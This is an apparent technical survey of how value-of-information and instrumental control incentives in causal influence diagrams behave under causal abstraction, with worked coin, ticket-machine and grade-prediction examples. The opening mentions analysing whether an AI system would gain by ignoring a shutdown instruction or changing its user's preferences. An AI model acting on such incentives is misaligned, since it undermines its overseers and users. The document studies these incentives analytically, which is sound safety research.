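# Value of information and control incentives under causal abstraction

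## Influence diagrams, incentives and coarser models

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its chance nodes represent uncertain facts, its decision nodes represent an agent's choices, and its utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to obtain. Arrows join the nodes and never form a loop. Decision analysts first used these diagrams to help people choose well. Researchers in AI safety and fairness have since used a causal version to work out, from the structure of a situation, what an agent gains by knowing or influencing something. For example, a designer can use it to ask whether a system would gain by ignoring a shutdown instruction or changing its user's preferences.

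The person who draws an influence diagram also chooses its level of detail. One modeller might give a patient's weight, diet and blood pressure separate nodes, while another uses a single node for health. Both may be right about the patient and still reach different conclusions about what a doctor or a program would benefit from learning or changing. Whether a conclusion holds across levels of detail depends on how the theory of incentives in influence diagrams fits with the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one.

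### Causal models with a gap for the agent

A structural causal model sets each variable in a system equal to a function of some other variables, called its parents, and its own noise term. All randomness comes from the noise terms, which are independent of one another in the models considered here. A background state is one setting of all the noise terms. Together with the functions, it determines the value of every variable. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

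The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged, so only X and the variables downstream of it can change. A soft intervention instead replaces the function for X with a different function of the same inputs.

In a simple guessing game, someone tosses a fair coin, Z, and hides it. The agent names a side, D, and earns U = 1 if D matches Z and U = 0 otherwise. The function for Z copies a noise term that is heads or tails with equal probability, and the function for U compares D with Z. The decision, D, has no function until the agent supplies one. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this kind of model a structural causal influence model.

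A policy π is the missing function for the decision. It maps what the agent observes to a decision, and it may also use a random number so that the agent can randomize its choice. Once a policy is fixed, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions are defined as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility (the expected sum, if there are several utility nodes). Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before choosing. The graph of the game is Z → U ← D, with no arrows into D, so the agent observes nothing before it chooses.

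### The value of knowing and the value of controlling

Write MEU(M) for the maximum expected utility in a model M, the highest average utility that any policy achieves there. The value of information of a variable X is the gain from seeing X before deciding:

VoI(X) = MEU(M with the arrow X → D) − MEU(M without it)

The formula applies only to variables that are not downstream of D, since an agent cannot observe the result of a choice before making it. In the game, an agent that cannot see the coin wins half the time whatever it says, and an agent that sees the coin always wins. So VoI(Z) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

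For the value of control, the agent chooses a policy and also a new function g that sets X from the inputs X already has:

VoC(X) = max over π and g of E[U when g sets X] − max over π of E[U]

In the game, the agent can fix the coin at heads, say "heads" and win every time, so VoC(Z) is also 0.5. Carey uses the same game and gives the same two figures. They are equal because of the payoffs in this game, and they differ in some variants on the same graph. The last three columns follow from the definitions.

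| Version of the game | Best average, coin hidden | VoI(Z) | VoC(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, a right guess pays 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin lands heads 90% of the time, a right guess pays 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fair coin, a right "heads" pays 3, a right "tails" pays 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fair coin, saying "heads" pays 1, the coin landing heads pays 1 more | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin with two heads, a right guess pays 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

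If "heads" is the agent's best answer however the coin lands, the coin still affects the agent's earnings, but seeing it wouldn't change what the agent says. Information has value only if it can change the agent's decision, while controlling the coin could raise the agent's earnings even if its answer stayed the same.

For a hidden variable with no causes, such as the coin, control is worth at least as much as information, because the agent can set the variable to the value it would most like to observe. This can fail when something else determines the variable. For example, if a display S copies the coin, observing the display is worth 0.5, but controlling it is worth nothing because changing the display doesn't change the coin.

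### Incentives that the agent can act on

Value of control does not depend on whether the agent can influence the variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, on such a measure, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it cannot make that happen. They wanted a concept for variables that an agent has both a reason and the means to influence. This concept is now called an instrumental control incentive.

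The definition takes some unpacking. Start with an optimal policy π and an observation o that the agent might make. Let X(d) be the value that X would have taken, in the same background state, had the decision been d. Now put that value in place of X while the decision itself stays as π makes it, and write U(X(d)) for the utility that results. The switch to d then reaches the utility only by the route through X. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π, some observation o of positive probability and some alternative decision d give

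E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

with both averages taken under π. The quantity U(X(d)) is a nested counterfactual: a value worked out under one supposition (the decision was d) and then carried into another (X is forced to that value).

In the hidden coin example, no guess changes the coin, so Z(d) = Z and the two sides are equal in every background state. Z therefore has no instrumental control incentive, even though its value of control is 0.5.

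An incentive of this kind needs a variable between the guess and the payment. Suppose a referee keeps a record R of whether the guess was right, and the record alone determines the payment, so that the graph contains D → R → U. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the only optimal guess is "heads", with an average payment of 0.9. Had the guess been "tails", the record would have been a win only 10% of the time, so the average of U(R(tails)) is 0.1, and R has the incentive. With a fair coin, the other guess would still reverse the record in every background state, but the gains and losses cancel and both averages are 0.5. R does not have the incentive in this case, because the definition compares averages.

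The order of the clauses can also matter. Carey and colleagues let both o and d depend on the policy. The formula in Carey's thesis attaches the incentive to a given observation and leaves open whether d may vary with the policy. The order makes no difference for the observation, because if every observation had some optimal decision without the effect, the agent could combine those decisions into one optimal policy without it. It can make a difference for d. Suppose X copies D, and the agent earns 1 whenever X and D agree. Every policy then earns 1, so every policy is optimal. Under the policy "always 0", replacing X with X(1) breaks the match; under "always 1", replacing X with X(0) does. Each policy has an alternative decision that changes the utility, but no single alternative does so for both. X has the incentive under the 2020 wording, which explicitly lets d depend on the policy.

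The definition has otherwise been stable. Carey's thesis includes "Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact", an extended version, then in review, of the 2021 conference paper that introduced the current terms. It extends the definitions from single variables to sets and keeps the formula for instrumental control incentives. It also restates response incentives using soft interventions. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some soft intervention on it would change the decision in some background state.

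The terminology has changed more than the concepts. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a summary of the 2021 work by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, explains that value of information and value of control used to be called "observation incentives" and "intervention incentives", and that instrumental control incentives were called "control incentives". It also gives an example similar to the coin example. An agent sees the present state of its environment, acts, and receives a reward that depends on the next state. The agent gains from knowing the present state and would gain from controlling it, but has no instrumental control incentive on it because it acts too late to influence it. The next state has value of control and an instrumental control incentive, but no value of information, because it does not exist yet when the agent chooses.

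### Reading incentives off the graph

All these definitions need numbers, but a modeller often has only the arrows. A graphical criterion is a test that uses the arrows alone. It is sound if no model on the graph has an incentive that the criterion rules out, and complete if it rules out every incentive that no model on the graph has.

A model, with its functions and probabilities, either *has* an incentive or lacks it. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model on that graph has it. The criteria below are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision, so they identify exactly which incentives such a graph admits.

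The test for value of information rests on d-separation, a rule for deciding from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once some variables are known. Take a path between two variables, ignoring the direction of its arrows, and let K be the set of known variables. K blocks the path in either of these cases:

- the path passes through a member B of K as a chain (→ B →) or as a fork (← B →);
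- the path contains a collider (→ B ←), and neither B nor anything downstream of B is in K.

K d-separates X and U if it blocks every path between them. X and U are then independent given K in every model on the graph. If K leaves a path open, they are dependent given K in at least one model on the graph.

An observation is requisite if it is not d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. To test a variable that the agent does not observe, one first adds an arrow from it to D. A graph admits positive value of information for X exactly when X passes this test. Carey gives the graph O → D → U as an example where O fails, because conditioning on D blocks the only path from O to U. The agent can pick the best d once and ignore O. The hidden coin Z passes because the arrow Z → U has no intermediate node that could block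 it.

The value of observing a variable is less obvious when the graph contains a collider. If a second fair coin, Y, has no effect on the pay, and a lamp, L, lights up when the two coins match, the graph contains Y → L ← Z → U. When the agent cannot see the lamp, the collider blocks the path and observing Y has no value. When the agent can see the lamp, the path is open and observing Y is worth 0.5, because the lamp and Y together determine Z, although the lamp alone gives no information about it. The value of knowing one variable thus depends on which others the agent observes, and a model that omits a lamp the agent can see will wrongly give Y a value of zero.

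The criterion for value of control is a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction of the graph. The minimal reduction is the graph with the arrow into D deleted from every observation that is not requisite. The deletion matters because control can be valuable through its effect on what the agent knows. Suppose the agent watches a display that shows the coin when a switch W is on and stays blank when it is off, and that W is on half the time. The agent wins 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. If it could keep the switch on, it would always win, so VoC(W) = 0.25. The only directed path from W to the utility runs through the display and the decision. If the display instead showed only the switch's position, the observation would not be requisite. Deleting its arrow would remove the path, so W would have no value of control.

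A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from D through X to a utility node. Carey's thesis proves both directions. Without such a path, replacing X with X(d) leaves the utility unchanged in every background state, so its average cannot change either. If there is such a path, one can build a model in which each variable on the path copies the previous one and the last is the utility. The agent's best choice is then D = 1, and replacing X with the value it would have had under D = 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0. The hidden coin Z does not meet the path condition, since no arrow leads from D to Z.

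Completeness was harder to prove for value of information. Carey credits the soundness of that criterion to earlier work, including Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998), and points out that its completeness does not follow from the properties of d-separation. An open path shows only that some model makes the utility depend on X, not that knowing X would raise the best attainable average utility, as the game in which "heads" always pays shows.

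If a graph does not admit an incentive, no model on that graph has it, but a model on a graph that admits the incentive may still lack it. For example, the record R satisfies the path criterion whether the coin is fair or biased, but has the incentive only when the coin is biased. Similarly, when the agent can see the coin, the graph still admits value of control for Z, but the value in the game is zero because the agent already wins every time. Whether an incentive survives coarsening is therefore a separate question for models and for graphs, and the answers can differ.

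### Making a model coarser

There are three ways to coarsen a model: drop a variable, merge several variables into one, or blur the values of a variable. In the game with a referee, dropping the record R turns D → R → U into D → U and doesn't change any bets. Merging two coins gives one variable with four values. Blurring keeps a variable but makes its values less detailed. These operations can be combined. For example, merging two coins and then blurring the result can give a variable that records only the number of heads.

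An incentive is *preserved* if both the fine and the coarse model have it, *created* if only the coarse model has it, and *erased* if only the fine model has it. The same terms apply to the incentives that a graph admits. The comparison requires a coarse variable that represents the fine one, so when a variable is dropped, only incentives on the remaining variables can be compared.

The effect of blurring depends on which values are merged. Suppose a die settles the game, with an even face F counting as heads and an odd one as tails. An agent that sees the exact face always wins, so VoI(F) = 0.5. If the agent sees only "odd" or "even", the value is still 0.5. If it sees only "low" (1 to 3) or "high" (4 to 6), the value falls to 1/6, because two of the three low faces are odd and two of the three high faces are even, so the agent wins 2/3 of its bets instead of 1/2. If it sees only which of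 the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 the face belongs to, the value is 0, since every pair holds one odd face and one even. This last blurring removes the value of information in the model, although the graph F → U ← D is unchanged and still admits positive value of information.

A coarse model should also predict the effects of interventions correctly. Intervening on the fine model and then translating the result into coarse terms should give the same result as translating first and carrying out the corresponding intervention on the coarse model. In other words, intervening and coarsening should commute. They do when the coarse values are "odd" and "even". For example, forcing a 2 and forcing a 4 both amount to "set it to even", and both have the same effect on who wins. The requirement fails for "low" and "high", because forcing a 1 and forcing a 2 both amount to "set it to low", but the guess "odd"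 is certain to win after a 1 and certain to lose after a 2. Published definitions of this requirement vary in strength, from equal probabilities under each allowed intervention to agreement in every background state.

A model can match every observed frequency and still fail the requirement. For example, suppose we drop the coin from the model with the display S in the other room, which copies the coin while the agent sees neither. Anyone who keeps records of S, D and U will notice that the agent wins exactly when its guess matches the display, and may draw the arrow S → U. The resulting coarse model matches all the frequencies, but in it, forcing the display to show heads changes which guess wins, whereas forcing the real display has no effect on the coin. The value of information of S is 0.5 in both models, but its value of control is 0 in the fine model and 0.5 in the coarse one, so the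 false arrow creates a control incentive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model, and this example shows why correlations do not suffice.

### What the definitions of abstraction leave out

The definitions of abstraction relate states, interventions and probabilities, but they do not include decisions, utilities or observations, and the incentive definitions depend on all three. They therefore do not settle whether commuting is enough to make a coarse model right about every incentive as well as every intervention.

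Value of information and value of control are differences between maxima, each taken over the policies available in the model. A coarse model in which the agent sees less or has fewer actions contains fewer policies, and the best policy in the original model may have no counterpart among them. The causal conditions allow this. Under these conditions, utility is also just another variable, so a map that merges a payment of 3 with a payment of 1 can be consistent with every cause and effect in the game and still change which guess is best.

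The instrumental control incentive raises a separate difficulty because it depends on what X would have been if the agent had made a different decision in the same background state. Carey observes that no experiment can measure such cross-world quantities without further assumptions. Therefore, even if two models give the same probabilities under every intervention, that agreement may not determine whether the incentive is present.

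Carey's thesis contains a warning of this kind about Q-learning, in which a program estimates the reward q(s, d) it can expect from each action d in each state s, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In a problem with two time steps, a modeller can treat the whole program as the agent and the reward as its utility. The action then affects the next state, which affects the reward, so the next state meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. If the modeller instead treats only the inner function that picks the highest q(s, d) as the agent, the utility is the estimate itself, the next state is a side effect of the choice, and there is no such incentive. Both models describe the same physical system, and Carey notes that any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the program's objective even when the second model shows no incentive. The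 models also define utility differently, so the difference between them is more than a loss of detail. Carey would like conclusions about incentives to depend less on such modelling choices, but no published theorem appears to state when a fine and a coarse model of the same system must agree about an incentive.

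## Two models that agree on every intervention but differ in a control incentive

Published definitions of causal abstraction range from loose to strict. The loosest compares only probabilities, which is not enough to determine whether a model has an instrumental control incentive. Two models can give the same probabilities under every intervention while only one of them has the incentive.

### Exact transformations

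*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) asks when two causal models describe the same system. Its example is cholesterol. Blood contains two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as the cause and used diets to change it. Some found that a higher total led to more heart disease and others found that it led to less, because a diet can raise the total by raising either LDL or HDL. A model with a single variable for total cholesterol therefore cannot predict how raising it will affect heart disease.

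An exact transformation rules this out by means of two maps. The abstraction map, τ (tau), sends each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse model. The intervention map, ω (omega), sends each allowed intervention on the fine model to one on the coarse model. The modeller decides which interventions to allow, and the list may be short. For every allowed intervention i, the maps must satisfy

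τ(probabilities in the fine model after i) = probabilities in the coarse model after ω(i)

In other words, intervening and coarsening must commute as far as probabilities go. Where τ merges several outcomes, one adds up their probabilities.

Rubenstein and colleagues put two more conditions on ω. Every allowed coarse intervention must have at least one fine counterpart, so that it can be physically carried out. The map must also preserve order. If one fine intervention forces at least everything that another forces, the same must hold of their coarse counterparts. For example, if someone removes one of a room's two light bulbs and then the other, the coarse model should not have to undo the first removal to represent the second.

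*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that this definition is too permissive. Any two models, even unrelated ones such as a guessing game and a kettle, are exact transformations of each other if each has a single background state with probability 1 and the only allowed intervention is doing nothing. The map τ sends every state of the game to the one state that actually occurs in the kettle model, and the map in the other direction is defined the same way. Because the allowed interventions don't include making a different guess, the models don't have to agree about what a choice would lead to. To compare incentives, the allowed interventions must at least include setting the decision.

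### Agreement in every background state

Even with a longer list of interventions, two models can also differ in ways that their probabilities don't show. Suppose a coin has two heads. In one model, the agent gets a reward for matching the coin, and in the other it gets the same reward for saying "heads". Every guess earns the same in both models, so they count as exact transformations of each other, but their rewards would differ if the coin could land tails.

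Beckers and Halpern therefore define a *uniform transformation*, which must stay exact whatever probabilities one gives to the background states of the fine model, provided that one may choose matching probabilities for the coarse model. They prove that this is the same as requiring a map of background states. The map must send each fine background state u to a coarse background state u′ so that, for every allowed intervention i,

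τ(outcome of i in state u) = outcome of ω(i) in state u′

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) calls a requirement of this kind pointwise counterfactual consistency. The two coin models fail it because, in a background state where the coin lands tails, guessing "heads" earns 0 in one model and 1 in the other.

Beckers and Halpern write that the unrelated models in their own example fail it too. This seems to be a mistake for the τ they specify, because one can map every background state of the game to the single state of the kettle that occurs, and the equation then holds for the only allowed intervention, which is to do nothing. A later requirement, that τ reach every coarse state, excludes the pair.

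Another of their examples passes the uniform test and bears directly on incentives. Two models each have the variables X1 and X2, both 0 or 1. In the first model, X2 copies X1. In the second, separate noise terms set X1 and X2, and neither variable affects the other. The first model allows interventions that force X1 to a value. The second allows only interventions that force X1 and X2 to the same value. Let τ leave states unchanged, and let ω translate "force X1 to 1" as "force X1 and X2 to 1". Both sides of the equation then give X1 = X2 = 1 in every background state. The same reasoning works for 0 and for translating from the second model to the first, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

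We can treat X1 as the agent's decision and X2 as its utility. In the first model, the agent gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1 and 0 by choosing 0, so it has an instrumental control incentive on its utility. In the second model, its choice doesn't affect its utility, so it has no such incentive. Translating from the first model to the second removes both the arrow X1 → X2 and the incentive, and translating in the other direction adds them. This happens because the intervention map turns "choose 1" into "choose 1 and have somebody set the utility to 1".

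### Letting the state map fix the intervention map

The remedy is to determine ω from τ. Forcing some fine variables leaves a set of fine states possible, and τ maps this set to a set of coarse states. ω translates the fine intervention to the coarse intervention that leaves exactly those coarse states possible, and is undefined if there is none.

For example, let τ map the states of two coins to the number of heads. Forcing both coins to show heads leaves only the value 2, so it translates as "set the number to 2". Forcing just one coin to show heads leaves 1 and 2 possible. No intervention on the number of heads leaves exactly those two values, so forcing one coin has no translation.

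If τ leaves states unchanged, "force X1 to 1" can only translate to itself. The pair in which X2 copies X1 in one model but not the other then fails, because forcing X1 changes X2 only in the model with copying.

Beckers and Halpern call the resulting relation a *τ-abstraction*. It requires that τ determines ω, that the background states have a map of the kind described above, and that both τ and the map of background states are surjective, meaning that every coarse state and every coarse background state has at least one fine counterpart. To show why surjectivity is needed, they add an invented switch to the coarse model. The switch is always on, and while it is on the coarse model behaves exactly like the fine one. With the switch off, anything may happen. If "off" gave the agent a utility of 10, the coarse model would give the switch a large value of control, although nothing in the fine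 model corresponds to it. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, also treat surjectivity as essential to any abstraction.

A τ-abstraction can leave out awkward interventions, but a *strong* τ-abstraction must allow every possible intervention on the coarse variables and give the right result for every fine intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the difference with an object near the ground. The fine variables are its speed, height and mass, and the coarse variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, since speed and height could compensate, so it translates to no intervention on the energies. But at a given speed and height, changing the mass changes both energies, so the energies do not form a strong τ-abstraction. They do form a τ-abstraction if we allow only interventions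 that set speed, height and mass together.

The strictest relation in the sequence is *constructive* abstraction, a strong abstraction in which the modeller sorts the fine variables into separate groups, computes each coarse variable from its own group, and drops any leftover variables. Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most common version in practice. They say it covers all three uses that Rubenstein and colleagues discuss: dropping variables, averaging over many small ones, and replacing a process in time with its final equilibrium. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also calls it the most common type of abstraction mapping.

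### Two ticket machines

The examples of exact and uniform transformations that go wrong all rely on restricted interventions or convenient probabilities. But an exact transformation can fail to preserve incentives even when it allows every intervention and leaves the variables unchanged. A small pair of models, built from the definitions, shows this.

A machine has a lever, D. The agent pulls it (D = 1) or leaves it alone (D = 0). The machine then issues a ticket in one of two colours, X = 0 or X = 1, and a desk pays 1 if the ticket has the winning colour. Pulling the lever earns another 0.5. A hidden fair coin, N, also 0 or 1, helps to decide the colours:

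- Model A: X = N and U = 1[X = N] + 0.5D
- Model B: X = N xor D and U = 1[X = N xor D] + 0.5D

1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. N xor D equals N if the agent leaves the lever alone and the opposite of N if the agent pulls it. In model A, the coin alone sets both the colour of the ticket and the winning colour, while in model B, pulling the lever switches both. In both models, the ticket the machine issues always wins.

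Nobody can see or force N, so it belongs to the background state. N influences both the ticket and the payment, whereas separate noise terms would each influence only one variable. Beckers and Halpern allow a shared background influence like this.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket colour X, with the lever at 0 or at 1 | Fair coin | Fair coin |
| Utility when only the lever is set, to d | 1 + 0.5d | 1 + 0.5d |
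| Utility when the lever is set to d and the ticket to x | 0.5d or 1 + 0.5d, equally likely | 0.5d or 1 + 0.5d, equally likely |
| Utility with D = 1 and the ticket that D = 0 would have produced | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first three rows cover the experiments that anyone could run. If someone forces the ticket to a colour, it matches the winning colour half the time in both models, because the winning colour is a fair coin toss whatever the lever does. If someone forces only the ticket and the agent sets the lever, the result is a mixture of the cases in the third row, with the same weights in both models for any given policy. Forcing U as well makes no difference, since nothing depends on U. The two models therefore give the same joint distribution of D, X and U under every hard intervention on these variables, meaning one that fixes some of them to constants.

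The best policy is also the same. Pulling the lever earns 1.5 and leaving it alone earns 1, so D = 1 is the only optimal choice.

The last row contains the quantity used to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the agent pulls the lever, but someone swaps its ticket for the one the machine would have issued, on the same toss, had the agent left the lever alone. That ticket has colour N in both models. In model A, N is still the winning colour, so the agent earns 1.5. In model B, pulling the lever makes the opposite colour win, so the agent earns 0.5. Only model B has an instrumental control incentive on X. The value of control doesn't distinguish the models, because the agent already earns 1.5, the maximum of U, which makes the value of control zero in both.

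Each model is an exact transformation of the other, with τ and ω both identity maps. An exact transformation can therefore create or remove a control incentive even when it doesn't merge or coarsen any of the variables it compares.

If both models included N as a node, one could tell them apart by forcing N to 0 and pulling the lever. The ticket would be 0 in model A and 1 in model B. Without N, no experiment on the remaining variables distinguishes the two, so a modeller who drops N from the detailed version of A may end up with B.

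No τ-abstraction that leaves the variables unchanged relates A and B, because it would need a map between their background states. When N = n in A, the ticket has colour n whatever the lever does. A matching background state N = m in B would need m to equal n when the lever is at 0 and the opposite of m to equal n when the lever is at 1. No m satisfies both conditions, so there is no map from the background states of A to those of B. The same argument rules out a map in the other direction.

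The pair already fails as a uniform transformation, because the models match only when the coin is fair. If N were 1 in 90% of tosses, pulling the lever would cut the share of tickets with colour 1 from 90% to 10% in model B but leave it at 90% in model A.

If a map of background states did exist that matched every outcome in every state, the incentive would carry over, as long as the probabilities of matching states agreed. The colour the ticket would have had under D = 0 is the result of one intervention, and the payment with that colour forced is the result of another. The map would match both results in every background state, so the average payment would also match.

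This argument needs X to mean the same thing in both models. Suppose a second modeller of machine A instead records whether the ticket's colour differs from the lever's position, X xor D. In machine A this new variable equals N xor D, and the rules of model B describe it correctly in every background state. B is then a τ-abstraction of A, for the interventions that have translations, and it has a control incentive on the ticket that A lacks. But the new variable is defined partly by the decision, so no intervention on machine A can fix it while leaving the lever free, and the abstraction is therefore not strong. In a constructive abstraction, the modeller could not use the lever in both the coarse decision and the coarse ticket.

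### When interventions settle the matter

In many models, one can work out a control incentive from experiments alone. The tool is the mediation formula of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the theory of causal models. It gives the average utility when the decision is d but X takes the value it would have had under another decision, d′:

average utility = sum over x of P(X = x after do(D = d′)) × E[U after do(D = d, X = x)]

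Each factor on the right is the result of an ordinary intervention. If the agent observes something before it decides, we compute both factors separately for each observation.

The formula works for the referee's record R in the game with the biased coin. For the guess "tails", it gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is the true value.

The formula assumes that the value X would have had under d′ carries no information about how U would respond to a forced value of X. A shared cause of X and U can break this assumption. If the decision does not influence that cause and the modeller can measure it, the modeller can correct for it by applying the formula separately for each value of the cause and then averaging. This correction is unavailable when the cause is hidden, as N is. For the ticket machines, the formula gives an average of 1 in both models, because a forced ticket wins half the time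 and the lever adds 0.5. The true averages are 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B.

A modeller could detect the shared cause by checking the formula at d = d′ = 1. Replacing the ticket with the one the machine would have issued anyway changes nothing, so the formula should return the ordinary payment of 1.5, but it returns 1. The modeller still can't identify which of the two machines they have from this mismatch.

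Making the shared cause visible is not always enough either. Suppose the machine shows the winning colour on a board, W, and prints a ticket, X, that copies the board. In one version W = N, and in the other W = N xor D. Both versions have X = W and U = 1[X = W] + 0.5D. Here N is the noise term of W, and no noise term affects more than one variable. The board still shows each colour half the time at either position of the lever, and the rules for the ticket and the payment are identical, so the two versions agree under every hard intervention on D, W, X and U. Yet when D = 1, swapping in the ticket that D = 0 would have produced leaves the payment at 1.5 in the version with W = N and lowers it to 0.5 in the other. This can happen because the decision may influence the shared cause. The payment then compares a ticket copied from the board as it would have been under D = 0 with the board as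 it is, and no experiment shows both at once.

In such cases, the incentive is truly counterfactual because it depends on how outcomes under different choices go together in the same background state. One can still require two models to agree about this without a map of background states. Lorenz and Tull describe a *counterfactual abstraction*, essentially a definition by Xia and Bareinboim, in which the models must agree on the joint probabilities of what would happen under several interventions. Machines A and B do not meet this requirement, because the tickets for D = 0 and D = 1 always have the same colour in A and never in B. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) also uses counterfactual distributions to define abstraction between probabilistic models.

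If the variables stay the same, models that agree in this way also have the same control incentives. The average payment after the swap depends, for each colour x, on how often the ticket would have been x under D = 0 and on what the agent would earn in those cases if the lever were pulled and the ticket forced to be x. The joint probabilities determine both.

We can check those probabilities if the fine model is a computer program, by rerunning it with the same random seed and a different choice to see both tickets. We can't do this with a physical coin, because nobody can be sure of repeating the same toss. Lorenz and Tull point out that the detailed model is perfectly known in research on the inner workings of neural networks, so such reruns are possible there.

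Two models with the same variables that agree on every intervention can differ in a control incentive, but they must agree on value of information. Both averages in the definition of value of information depend only on the joint probabilities of the observations and the utility after each forced decision.

### Are strong abstractions always constructive?

In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable has its own group of fine variables, so a modeller who finds an incentive on a coarse variable knows which fine variables to examine. The definition of a strong abstraction doesn't guarantee such groups. Beckers and Halpern conjectured, but did not prove, that a strong τ-abstraction is also constructive, perhaps if it meets "a few minor technical conditions".

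One of their examples suggests why it might be true. The example has three independent fair bits, X1, X2 and X3, and two coarse variables that both depend on X3. Y1 is 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and Y2 is 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. Forcing X3 to 0 leaves every combination of Y1 and Y2 possible, so it translates to doing nothing at the coarse level. But it raises the probability that both coarse variables are 0 from 1/8 to 1/4, so sharing X3 makes a strong abstraction impossible.

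*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) proves the conjecture for the case where both models and τ are linear and effects along different paths do not cancel out. It first shows that two coarse variables can never depend on the same fine variable, and the rest of the proof follows from this.

John Wentworth doubted the general conjecture in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a forum post about the paper, because the parts of a system can change which other parts they interact with. He first proposed, as a counterexample, a fluid as an abstraction of its particles, but withdrew it in the comments because it is not a τ-abstraction. He then suggested a model that scrambles some of its variables and a coarse model that unscrambles them, and invited readers to look for flaws. A commenter who had tried to build counterexamples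 reported that each one either was not strong or contained causal loops.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, claim to have examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. In one, the fine variables A and B are real numbers, and the coarse variables are two concepts that combine them, such as A + B and A − B. This example does not seem to meet the original definition of a strong abstraction. Setting A + B while leaving A − B free would require moving A and B together along a line, which no intervention that fixes A, B or both can do. Their other example puts three concepts in a two-dimensional space. The three values then can't vary independently, so τ cannot be surjective.

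Lorenz and Tull still treated the conjecture as open in February 2026. They argue that the intuition behind it depends on restricting the fine model to interventions that set variables to constants, as Beckers and Halpern do.

A noise-free version of Wentworth's idea satisfies the original definition and is small enough to check by hand. Two coins, C1 and C2, feed a left and a right display through a switch, S. When S = 0, the left display shows C1 and the right shows C2. When S = 1, they swap. The coarse model keeps the coins, drops the switch, and adds two variables. Z1 is the value shown on the display assigned to the first coin, and Z2 is the value shown on the display assigned to the second. The model's rules are Z1 = C1 and Z2 = C2.

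Moving the switch leaves both new variables unchanged, so it translates as doing nothing. Forcing the left display alone has no translation, because what that display represents depends on the switch. Setting the switch to 0 and forcing the left display translates as "set Z1", and it leaves Z2 equal to C2 in both models. Setting the switch to 0 and forcing the right display does the same for Z2. Forcing both displays to the same value without touching the switch sets Z1 and Z2 to that value. Checking the remaining combinations in this way shows that every coarse intervention has a fine counterpart and that the models agree in every background state. The abstraction is strong, but it is not constructive, because Z1 and Z2 both depend on the switch and on both displays.

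The conjecture as first stated allowed for technical conditions, so this example does not refute it, but it shows that some condition is necessary. A strong abstraction need not match each coarse variable with its own set of fine variables. So if the coarse model gives an agent an incentive to control Z1 and none to control Z2, the modeller has no separate part of the machine in which to look for that incentive.

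## Grade prediction, where a detail with no effect carries information

Value of information can disappear even under constructive abstraction, the strictest relation in the sequence. A constructive abstraction may drop a variable that influences nothing else in the model, including one that an agent would benefit from observing.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes a university that uses a program to predict its applicants' grades. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. In the diagram, race influences which school an applicant attended, the school influences the quality of their education, and education influences the grade. Gender has no influence on the grade and no link to its causes. High school is therefore the only requisite observation.

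The high school in this diagram helps cause the grade and carries information about it. A smaller model separates these two roles. Let Z be the quality of an applicant's school, which is good (1) or poor (0) with equal probability, and let the grade, G, equal Z. An education office gives each school a code, C, which also equals Z. The program predicts a grade, D, and earns U = 1 if D = G and 0 otherwise. The graph is C ← Z → G → U ← D.

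The code works like the display that copied the hidden coin. Seeing it is worth 0.5 to the program. As long as the program can't see the code, the code's value of control is 0, because changing the code on a form doesn't change anyone's grade. The program also has no instrumental control incentive on the code, because the prediction doesn't influence it.

Controlling the code can be valuable once the program sees it, as with the switch that turned on the coin's display. Suppose the office misprints one code in five. A program that reads the printed code is right 80% of the time. If it could make every code match the school's quality, it would always be right, a gain of 0.2.

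### Dropping the code

The definitions of abstraction require a function for every variable, but the decision D has none until the agent picks a policy. One way to keep the decision open is to give D its own noise term, so that it can take either value regardless of the other variables. The full model contains Z, C, G, D and U. The coarse model drops C and leaves the rules for the other four variables unchanged.

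This is a constructive abstraction in which Z, G, D and U each form a group of one and C is left over. Forcing C leaves every combination of the other four possible, so it translates to no intervention. Forcing C also has no effect on the other four in the full model, whatever the background state, because none of them depends on C. Forcing C along with other variables translates to forcing the others alone, and the outcomes again match. Rubenstein and colleagues prove more generally that removing any set of variables that have no children is an exact transformation.

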